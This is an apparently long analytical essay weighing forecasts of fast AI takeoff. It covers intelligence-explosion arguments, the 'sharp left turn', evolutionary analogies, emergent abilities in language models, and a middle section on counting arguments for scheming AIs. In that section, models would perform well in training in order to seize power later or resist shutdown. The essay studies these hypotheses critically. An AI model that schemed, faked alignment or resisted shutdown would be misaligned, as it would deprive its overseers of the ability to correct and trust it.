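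A second error is to infer that an intelligence explosion would be sudden because it is possible in principle. Even if recalcitrance does fall as 1/I, the relation doesn't specify how long one unit of time lasts. If it is ten years, the system takes five years to double and nine to improve tenfold. The word "explosion" describes the shape of that curve, so a forecast of days or months needs separate evidence about how long each round of improvement takes.

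### From source code to training runs

In Yudkowsky's scenario for a fast takeoff, the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more hardware. Rewriting makes sense for a program whose ability lies in code that a good enough programmer could read and revise. But a present-day model's ability lies in its billions of weights, and nobody knows which ones to change by hand. Its source code mostly describes the shape of the network and the training procedure, and a better procedure doesn't improve the model until someone pays for a training run.

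Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", so his argument did not depend on editable source code. But the premise that each round of improvement is quick requires either editable source code or an equally fast way to make changes.

Yudkowsky's reactor example shows how much a delay can matter. In the first human-made self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count grew that slowly because the reaction relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that fission products release late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories.

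A training run causes a similar delay. Suppose each round multiplies some agreed measure of ability by 1.1, so doubling takes a little over seven rounds. If a round is an hour of editing code, ability doubles in about seven hours. If each round needs a 47-day pretraining run, like the Olmo model's, doubling takes about eleven months, not counting research time. Repeating a run with the same data, network size and method would end at about the same loss, so each round also needs a better method or more compute.

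Some improvements don't require a new training run. MIRI's example is an AI that finds a more efficient way to do its neural-network calculations, patches itself and restarts. This can bring a quick gain, as can more inference compute or a better harness, but a forecaster who relies on such gains should show that they continue round after round.

### Whether the growth would last

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. Most advocates expect machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. An intelligence explosion in the usual sense therefore requires faster-than-exponential growth that continues for a long time.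 World population once appeared to grow that way, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad argues that such a claim needs equally strong evidence, and that showing an explosion is physically possible is not enough. He also doubts the claim because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

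The semiconductor figure can support either side. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law over that period because companies kept adding labour and money. If AI systems did the research, every improvement would add to the labour available for the next one. Diminishing returns would then prevent an explosion only if ideas became harder to find faster than the research workforce grew. Thorstad's examples show that recalcitrance usually rises, which is enough to reject R = 1/I as a default assumption. How steeply it rises in AI research is an empirical question, covered in the section on models of self-accelerating research.

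### The case for gradual progress

Ben Garfinkel found the classic arguments convincing at first, but less so after going through them step by step. In an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he objected that they relied on toy thought experiments and abstract concepts such as optimisation power. He added that they often involved a massive jump by a single system without giving good reason to expect one. He still supported work on AI safety.

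He suggested that AI might instead develop gradually, with systems each year becoming able to do some tasks that only people could do before, and individual systems slowly becoming more general. Reaching "human-level AI" would then be one step of many. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most of those things, and many other highly capable systems would exist alongside it.

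Paul Christiano similarly expects a gap, probably of years, between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI. AI that speeds up research a little should come before AI that speeds it up a lot, so progress should start to accelerate well before AI reaches the human level. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that superintelligence would therefore arrive sooner on this view than on Bostrom's if the research is equally difficult. Christiano also says nearly everyone in the field agrees that progress would already be very fast by the time human-level AI existed. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether powerful AI would emerge suddenly, and much less about whether progress would be explosive afterward.

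Hanson's case is more economic. In Yudkowsky's summary, which he says Hanson had not confirmed, no single AI would contribute much compared with a world economy of more than seven billion people, so improvements in AI would come mostly from that economy and not from one system's work on itself. Growth would accelerate continuously as AI labour became cheaper. Hanson still predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

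The self-improvement argument implies a sudden jump only if one also assumes a threshold. Systems slightly below it would make a few improvements and stall, while systems slightly above it would keep improving. Nuclear reactors have such a threshold for known physical reasons. Defenders of an AI threshold have mostly inferred it from the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

### How often technologies have jumped

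Without a specific reason to expect a threshold, one can look at how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a metric that had been growing by 2 a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

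They found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends and jumps of at least a hundred years in 15. After they removed cases where the trend was too short or noisy for a jump to mean much, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) still had a jump of a century or more, produced by ten events. The rate was about one such jump per thousand years of each trend. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat the 32% as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

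In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that large jumps were uncommon, but more common than she had thought. An older AI Impacts page had counted only around five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate. Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a ten-year jump.

Some jumps had a physical cause. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range. When Alcock and Brown flew across nonstop in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. If a plane in 1903 had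 had the Wright brothers' speed and enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. That curve implied arbitrarily large ships in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

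*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong essay, argues that jumps in technology are not uncommon. Its sample is 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. The essay judges that 19 of them had a jump and 13 more might have had one, and it classes 12 jumps as big, equal to 24% of the sample. If a third of the big ones met AI Impacts' stricter standard, four would remain, or 8%. The essay argues that this standard is too strict because it excludes the fall in book prices after the European printing press.

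One person made these judgements, mostly from Wikipedia articles. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that categories as broad as robotics contain many technologies, so most such categories would include a jump even if jumps were rare. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the essay also estimates about one chance in a thousand per year for a typical technology. For AI, its author raised the lifetime chance to 30% but admitted that the adjustment was not principled.

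All these figures come from periods when humans did the research, and the essay notes that the probabilities might not apply once that changes. They are a reasonable starting point for judging sudden emergence, but they offer little guidance on explosive aftermath, because the argument for it is that AI systems would take over the research. A more relevant objection to explosive aftermath, from AI Impacts, is that positive feedback loops are common but very few become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world around them.

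### Restating the argument for a training pipeline

Cegłowski had made the training objection himself, saying that current AI systems are relatively simple mathematical objects trained on huge amounts of data, and that most ways of improving them seem to involve adding more data. MIRI answered that this might or might not be true, and that the case for early safety work did not depend on it. This is a sensible defense of early safety work, but it gives no reason to expect a fast takeoff.

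MIRI's better replies concern how machines learn and who improves them. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 20 years has about 100,000 consultations, roughly as many as Britain's health service handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on a year of the health service's records would therefore learn from about 50,000 years' worth of one doctor's consultations. Training on data can be very fast by human standards, although records of what doctors did are much more useful for training a system to match doctors than to far surpass them. MIRI also noted that people already used computer chips to design better chips, and were just starting to use machine learning to improve machine learning.

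Good's argument can be restated with that second loop alone, without a program that edits itself. AI systems could write training code, run experiments, produce examples and build graders, and each new model could do all of this better than the last. OpenAI's use of text from earlier models to train GPT-6 Astra is a small part of such a loop. Yudkowsky had moved in this direction by 2017. He wrote that he would now speak of "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. He pointed to the rapid progress of Go programs, which had involved nothing he would call a self-improving seed AI.

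Good's argument assumes that improvements keep producing further improvements and that each round is quick. The first assumption can still apply when AI systems are improved by training weights rather than rewriting source code, and researchers can try to measure whether it holds. The second is unsupported unless the forecaster shows how AI systems would shorten or avoid experiments and training runs. Until someone does that, and chooses a measure of ability in advance, Good's argument is a reason to take accelerating AI research seriously but not a grounded forecast of a leap within days or months.

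## Arguments from human evolution and from the range of possible minds

People who expect a threshold in AI progress mostly infer it from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor several million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors and gone to the Moon. If a small biological change could make that much difference, perhaps a small change to an AI system could too. The weakness of this argument is that its evidence comes from natural selection, whereas AI systems get their abilities from training.

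### The sharp left turn

The best-known recent version comes from Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises far beyond the situations in its training, a change he calls a "sharp left turn". The AI would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Soares compares this to humans reaching the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

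Soares uses the term for a jump in an AI's ability that he expects to coincide with a failure of its alignment, meaning the match between its behaviour and what its developers intended. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and hunger and sexual desire once worked well for this. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Similarly, an AI that had accepted shutdown in every test might resist it after becoming much more capable.

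Soares attributes the difference to what training rewards. Accurate thinking helps with almost every task, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same general methods. No equally strong pressure pushes its goals towards the ones people want, so he calls the goal a "free parameter". The sharp left turn doesn't require an AI that improves itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

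Soares says he is summarising his position rather than arguing for it, and he doesn't estimate how long the turn would take. He also admits that his view is hard to test, because good behaviour in present models does not count against it and he thinks most of the advance evidence he expects is already in. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he does not specify those levels.

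### What natural selection rewarded

On the simplest reading of the chimpanzee case, a threefold increase in brain size was enough to separate humans from chimpanzees. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, a network three times larger takes nine times the compute to train. At fivefold growth a year, the middle of Sarma and colleagues' range, developers could have taken such a step about every 16 months since 2010, or roughly a dozen times. No single step has had an effect like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. A defender can correctly answer that brains also grew many times before the increase that mattered, but then the comparison gives no way to tell which increase would matter for AI.

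In a passage quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Paul Christiano uses natural selection to explain why humans so quickly became far more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees were under little selection for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so a simple change might have made them far better at all three. Individuals also gain little from teaching the next generation, even when the group gains a great deal. Christiano argues that traits can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for them. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so he expects it to improve more smoothly.

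Yudkowsky answers this passage in a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He grants that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, but he argues that natural selection did not reward humans for building nuclear plants either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also do nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and the change from a chimpanzee-like brain took few new genes. He concludes that some small changes in design can open up many fields at once. He also accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and AI development does not show that AI progress will be smooth.

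Yudkowsky is right that one case proves such a change is possible. But it is much weaker evidence of how often people looking for useful AI would come across such a change, or how many less general systems they would build first. The case is also not a random sample, since only a species that had made such a leap could ask about it.

Ngo asks whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether humans will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Christiano's argument needs both to be true, and Ngo gives them probabilities of 50% and 30%, which he calls very rough. Culture may have been little use to animals that copied one another badly. If each copy of a skill succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − p). That is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100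 at 99%. A steady improvement in copying could therefore make culture abruptly more valuable, even if selection had favoured culture all along. But the formula applies to a single skill. Some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

People can also overlook good ideas. Ngo's example is the neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. He says that if compute keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed, the eventual jump may be larger. In scaling research, two years passed before Hoffmann's team corrected the Kaplan team's training advice. The measured effect of the correction was about the same as doubling the compute at Gopher's size. So developers do miss simple improvements, but the gain from this one was far smaller than the leap in human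 evolution.

### Genomes, brains and training runs

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the leap in human abilities had a cause that AI development lacks. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only changes in the genome carry over. Humans also pass on learning through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would still move about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. In his account, individual brains had been improving smoothly, and the leap came when their learning began to accumulate across generations.

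Pope's figures are assumptions, and a brain update is not the same unit as a change in the gene pool. But his argument has a lot of room for error, because on these figures culture would slow to the pace of genetic evolution only if people passed on about a billionth of what they learned.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights, puts what is learned directly into the model. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), disagrees with Pope about the risk of a sharp left turn but agrees that evolution is a poor model of training. Both compare training to learning within a lifetime. The table shows which terms correspond on each view.

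| Human history | If training resembles evolution | If training resembles a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' search for better designs and settings |
| Genome | Weights | Training code |
| Learning within a lifetime | What a model works out while running | Gradient descent |
| Culture | Notes and results kept between sessions | Human text, and text written by earlier models |

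The lifetime comparison fits better in most respects. A language model's weights contain a good deal of French and chemistry, while a genome contains neither. Training code is more like a genome, because it determines how the network learns but contains almost none of what the network learns. Pretraining also gives a model centuries of accumulated human knowledge at the outset, so language models have already had the gain that Pope thinks caused the human leap.

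But people keep learning throughout their lives, while a model's weights stay fixed after training. A reasoning model loses what it works out during a task when the session ends, unless software saves it or developers train on it. This resembles the loss of an animal's learning at death, so the table's evolutionary column fits today's models better than it fitted those of 2023.

On Pope's account, the size of any human-style leap from AI models keeping everything they worked out would depend on how much learning had been going to waste. He puts the disparity in the human case at around a billionfold. Matching that would mean spending a billion times as much on running models as on training them, which would take roughly 900 to 9,000 times the world's annual output, based on Sarma and colleagues' figures for the cost of the largest training runs. A much smaller disparity, of ten or a hundred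 times, is possible and could matter.

Developers also discard learning when they train a new model from scratch. Suppose a company does one record-size training run a year, each with five times the compute of the last. The compute of all its earlier runs then adds up to a quarter of the latest run's (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on). Recovering everything learned in those runs would be like adding 25% to the latest run's compute, which lowers the reducible loss by only about 4% under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

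Researchers have built training methods that, like evolution, have an inner and an outer loop. One that Pope cites, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop than in the outer loop. Later work removed almost all of the inner-loop computation and got about the same performance.

### Is evolution no evidence at all?

Pope concludes that forecasters should not refer to evolution, even as an illustration, when predicting how fast AI will develop. His explanation does not support a conclusion this strong. If humans had developed technology gradually over millions of years, that would have been some evidence against sudden leaps in AI. The fact that they did not must therefore be at least slight evidence for such leaps.

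How much the human leap counts as evidence depends on how confident one is in Pope's explanation of it. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that learning systems in general tend to make such leaps, and thinks this tendency would have made the human leap certain. Let q be the probability that humans would have leapt without it. If q is 1, as Pope's account implies, the estimate stays at 20%. If q is 0.5, it rises to 33%, and if q is 0.1, it rises to 71%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the estimate depends heavily on q, which is why the dispute is mostly about what caused the human leap.

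Pope's account of that cause has some gaps. Many animals pass on more than their genes, so this ability cannot be the whole explanation. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching others, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. A reader commenting on Pope's essay asks why farming societies later pulled so far ahead of other human groups, which also had culture. Larger populations and more accumulated knowledge may explain this, but that would be a different mechanism from the one Pope describes.

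Byrnes thinks progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them, and that Pope mainly discusses the sharing and leaves out the last two steps. Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense, and their judgement improves with practice. A chess program can use the rules of the game to judge its play, and proof-checking software can check formal mathematics, but there is no equivalent for law, military strategy or running a business.

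Byrnes wrote that the publicly available models of the time did not combine all three ingredients to any significant degree, but said this might change within a year. He expects systems that do combine them to go far beyond existing human knowledge. He guesses that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

Byrnes's argument for a jump is better than the chimpanzee comparison because he specifies what current systems lack. RL with checkable answers already provides a limited version of all three ingredients, since the model generates attempts, the grader selects among them, and the changes to the weights accumulate. His argument therefore depends on whether a model can learn good judgement in fields without a reliable grader. Researchers can test this on current models, unlike a claim about human ancestors.

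Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data. One could object that both processes resemble culture, in which one generation prepares what the next will learn from. Pope accepts some resemblance but expects a less abrupt change than humans went through, because neither process would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. The speed of a takeoff would depend on how much additional AI labour accelerates AI research, which the resemblance to culture doesn't determine.

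He also rejects the evolutionary argument about goals. Modern people each learn their behaviour afresh rather than carrying it into cities from the ancestral environment, so the proper comparison is with a new training run on different data.

Byrnes replies with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs the human brain and its basic drives 100,000 years ago and comes back today. Ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control would surprise her, even though she designed the drives behind them. The story is a reasonable warning about systems that keep learning and inventing without supervision. But as Byrnes acknowledges, AI developers can check on their systems much more often than Ev did.

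### Counting possible minds and goals

Another argument is that human minds occupy a small part of the range of possible minds, so an AI would probably have goals very different from ours. This argument is about an AI's goals, not how quickly it would improve. But like the evolutionary argument, it replaces the results of training with something else, in this case a uniform distribution in which every possible mind or goal is equally likely.

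The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more careful version in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Many more goals are compatible with scheming than with sincerely wanting to do the task, which requires fairly specific goals. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since performing well now would help it pursue that goal later.

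Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" counting argument, which does not assume that all these goals are equally likely. On this argument, scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training would avoid it. He estimated about a 25% chance of scheming for goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with ordinary methods.

Nora Belrose and Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network learns the correct yes-or-no answer for 924 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten zeros and ones, leaving 100 unseen. Then 2^100 rules, or about 10^30, fit the training data perfectly and differ only on the unseen strings. If each rule were equally likely, the network would get about half of the unseen answers right, and its chance of getting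 at least 90 right would be less than two in 10^17. Real networks often do very well on unseen examples, so training does not choose among rules this way. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, who proposed the training stories behind the SOURCE test, replied that they had counted the wrong things. He said they should have counted programs or settings of the network's weights, and counted simpler ones more heavily. Such a count can predict that networks generalise. This is a good reply to the claim that every counting argument fails, but it also means that the result depends on the weighting.

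Suppose there are a million scheming goals, and training is on average one ten-millionth as likely to produce each of them as to produce the intended goal. The odds are then ten to one against scheming. If each is instead one hundred-thousandth as likely, the odds are ten to one in favour of scheming. Counting the possible goals doesn't establish these relative likelihoods, so they have to be estimated from evidence about training.

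That applies to low estimates too. Refuting the counting argument removes a reason to expect scheming but does not show that training avoids it. The success of networks on unseen examples shows that training strongly favours some rules over others, but training may not favour the goals developers intend, since a schemer's goal might be simpler.

### When an analogy is evidence

A comment on Soares's essay imagines someone before the industrial revolution who knows that matter and energy are fundamentally the same. That person might predict that people with access to enormous amounts of energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter. But making even a person-sized amount of matter takes far more energy than humans can generate. An analogy can likewise be right about a shared principle and still give a badly wrong forecast if nobody has measured the quantities.

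Ngo's copying example is a more useful analogy because its formula can also apply to AI. If an AI must get every step of a task right and has the same probability p of success at each step, the average number of steps up to the first error is again 1/(1 − p). Raising p from 95% to 99% multiplies that number by five. Researchers can check whether errors on real tasks follow this pattern. The errors may not, because a model can sometimes notice and correct its mistakes.

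Evolution would be better evidence about AI if someone could identify the cause of the human leap, find the same cause in an AI system and measure its effect. Developers could, for example, vary how much a model retains from earlier sessions. A small increase that brought large gains across many unrelated fields would support the evolutionary argument. To study which goals training tends to produce, researchers could train many models by the same method from different random starting weights and record how each behaves in situations that training did not cover. The frequency of each behavior would be a much better guide than a count of possible goals, though scheming models might behave well to avoid detection.

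The evolutionary argument fails on SOURCE because Soares does not identify a training step or signal that would produce sudden general ability. It also fails on DEPENDENCE because it relies on a likeness between training and natural selection, which differ in where learning is stored and how much of it is lost. The argument shows that a leap is possible, but doesn't give good grounds for forecasting one. The counting argument fails on DEPENDENCE because its conclusion can reverse when the assumed probabilities change. Even if it succeeded, it would not predict a sudden jump.

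## Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew

Language models provide more direct evidence about sudden gains than human evolution does. Around 2020 to 2022, researchers noticed that several families of models failed completely at some tasks until they reached a certain size, and then did them fairly well. Pretraining loss fell smoothly as the models grew. If abilities often arise this way, they can surprise people even when a scaling law is smooth.

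### The first claims

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed about 10^23 operations before its scores rose. In another test, Word in Context, models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes, but Google's PaLM did better with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 training operations.

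GPT-3's developers had suggested that its architecture or training objective might explain its failure on Word in Context, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM's success without that change also refuted their guess.

The jumps look sudden partly because there were few models to compare. The next smaller PaLM model was trained with about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, so the improvement happened somewhere within a roughly ninefold range of compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it takes about 16 months to grow that much. Without PaLM models of intermediate size, the results cannot show how steep the rise was.

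### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a curve

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) traced many of the jumps to how researchers had scored the answers. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^20.

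| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Share of whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The first model would score zero on almost any test, because it answers only about one question in a million correctly. The last two models differ by only nine percentage points in per-token accuracy, but someone who saw only their test scores might conclude that the larger one had learned arithmetic and the smaller one had not.

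The same formula shows how a smooth fall in loss can produce a long flat stretch in scores. The loss per token is −ln p, so the share of right answers is e^(−20 × loss). Suppose this loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute, starting from p = 0.5. The share of right answers then goes from 0.0001% to 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. It stays at or below 3% through the first two increases, but the climb from 3% to 65% still takes a thousandfold increase in compute. On these assumptions, all-or-nothing scoring explains the long period of failure better than it explains a leap between two similar models.

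Schaeffer's team tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly as the models grew. When they still scored whole answers but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

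They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores. One gives credit only if the answer exactly matches the reference answer, and the other only if the model's most probable option in a multiple-choice question is correct. This suggests that the scoring made abilities seem to emerge, but widely used scores would turn up in many of the claims even if scoring had caused none of them.

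Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the explanation. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even among models that still scored at about chance. But they could not predict from the loss at what size the score would rise.

The calculation also depends on errors being independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. If a model either can or can't carry digits, its mistakes will be concentrated in fewer answers, and it will get a larger share of whole answers right than p^20.

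### Jumps that remain under other scores

Users often need the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a nearly correct account number is useless. For these users, the rise from 12% to 82% is a real change in what the model can do, even if it comes from a small improvement per token. How much the change matters depends on whether they can check the answers. Someone who can easily test each attempt would need about eight attempts on average to get a correct answer from the weaker model, which may be good enough.

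Some jumps also remain when researchers give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets throughout training, and trained 28 smaller models from scratch as a further check. They compared scores with pretraining loss rather than model size because larger models don't always score higher. For example, LLaMA-13B can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, despite being trained with less compute.

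Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, the scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, the GSM8K math word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, so they are closer to two kinds of task than to four independent examples.

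Du's team also tried continuous scores on the two sets of exam questions. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved before the threshold, but a model can improve this score without getting any better at the subject. A model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, where lower is better, and one that gives each of the four options 25% gets 0.75. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that the model has become less overconfident. Schaeffer's team had used the Brier score as evidence that LaMDA's jumps disappeared, so it matters whether LaMDA's scores became better than an even guess would get.

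*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) offers some support from much smaller models. It found that several abilities to recall and continue sequences appeared at about the same loss in models of most sizes.

A threshold in loss is less mysterious than a threshold in size, but researchers can't tell where the next one is just from knowing that one exists. They found the value of 2.2 only after some models had passed it. That value also doesn't apply to other companies' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, and such a bend in the curve is a much weaker finding than a leap from no ability to mastery.

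### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for early signs in models that still scored at about chance. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each on varying amounts of data for a task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage of pretraining, and more data moved that point further. The team described this with the formula

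E = k(log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants to fit. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for a model that has had no fine-tuning on the task. They then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out the most capable of the saved models, the team also measured how far ahead the method works:

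| Task | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the best model used for the prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

At fivefold growth a year, these correspond to about five to eleven months of warning. For abilities that smaller models already have to some degree, OpenAI has made predictions across a thousandfold increase in compute.

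The standard for success was also generous, because a prediction could meet it and still be off by more compute than the advance warning it was supposed to give. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss of an efficient run of 10^22 operations by 0.1 takes about eight times the compute. This comparison is rough because OpenLLaMA was trained on different data. Many of the actual errors were also much smaller than 0.1.

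The team also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which every LLaMA 2 model scored below 0.2%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) if Meta kept scaling on the same data. Testing this would require training such a model. The forecast covers only that kind of scaling, so a change in the training data or method could bring the ability much sooner without proving the prediction wrong.

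### Different results from the same training

Researchers usually train only one model at each size, which can make a gradual change look abrupt. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which set details such as the starting weights. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that largely succeeded and a group that largely failed. As model size increased, the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped.

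Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, and would probably report that the ability had emerged. The developer also has a 9% chance of seeing the opposite result, which would make the larger model seem to have lost the ability.

The split remained when Zhao's team used a continuous score based on loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created it. The results across the whole set of runs also changed abruptly in one respect, when the models reached three layers and a group of highly successful runs appeared. This happened well before most runs succeeded, so the size at which a single model first shows an ability can be well above the smallest size that could learn it.

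Training a large model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the team instead took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset two of its last layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero because they could not answer in the right format. At 10%, some still scored near zero while others reached 25%, the level of chance, or higher. Above 20%, all 80 scored at around chance or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level when MMLU made up 10% of the data. Much of this jump therefore came from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question rather than learning law or history.

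### Abrupt learning inside small networks

The best-known abrupt change in small networks is grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and performs at chance on new ones. Then, sometimes long afterwards, it begins to solve new ones almost perfectly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one proposed explanation, in which memorised answers and a general method compete inside the network.

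Large models may learn many skills abruptly without any visible jump in loss. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that language modelling consists of many separate small skills, and that larger networks learn more of them. If a model learns 10,000 equally important skills at different times, each one contributes a ten-thousandth of the total improvement. The average loss then falls smoothly even if the model learns each skill in an instant.

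The averaging works less well when many tasks depend on the same skill. For example, all 57 MMLU subjects require the same answer format, so a model that learns the format can improve its scores on all of them at once. The hypothesis is unproven, but it shows how abrupt learning could be consistent with a smooth scaling law.

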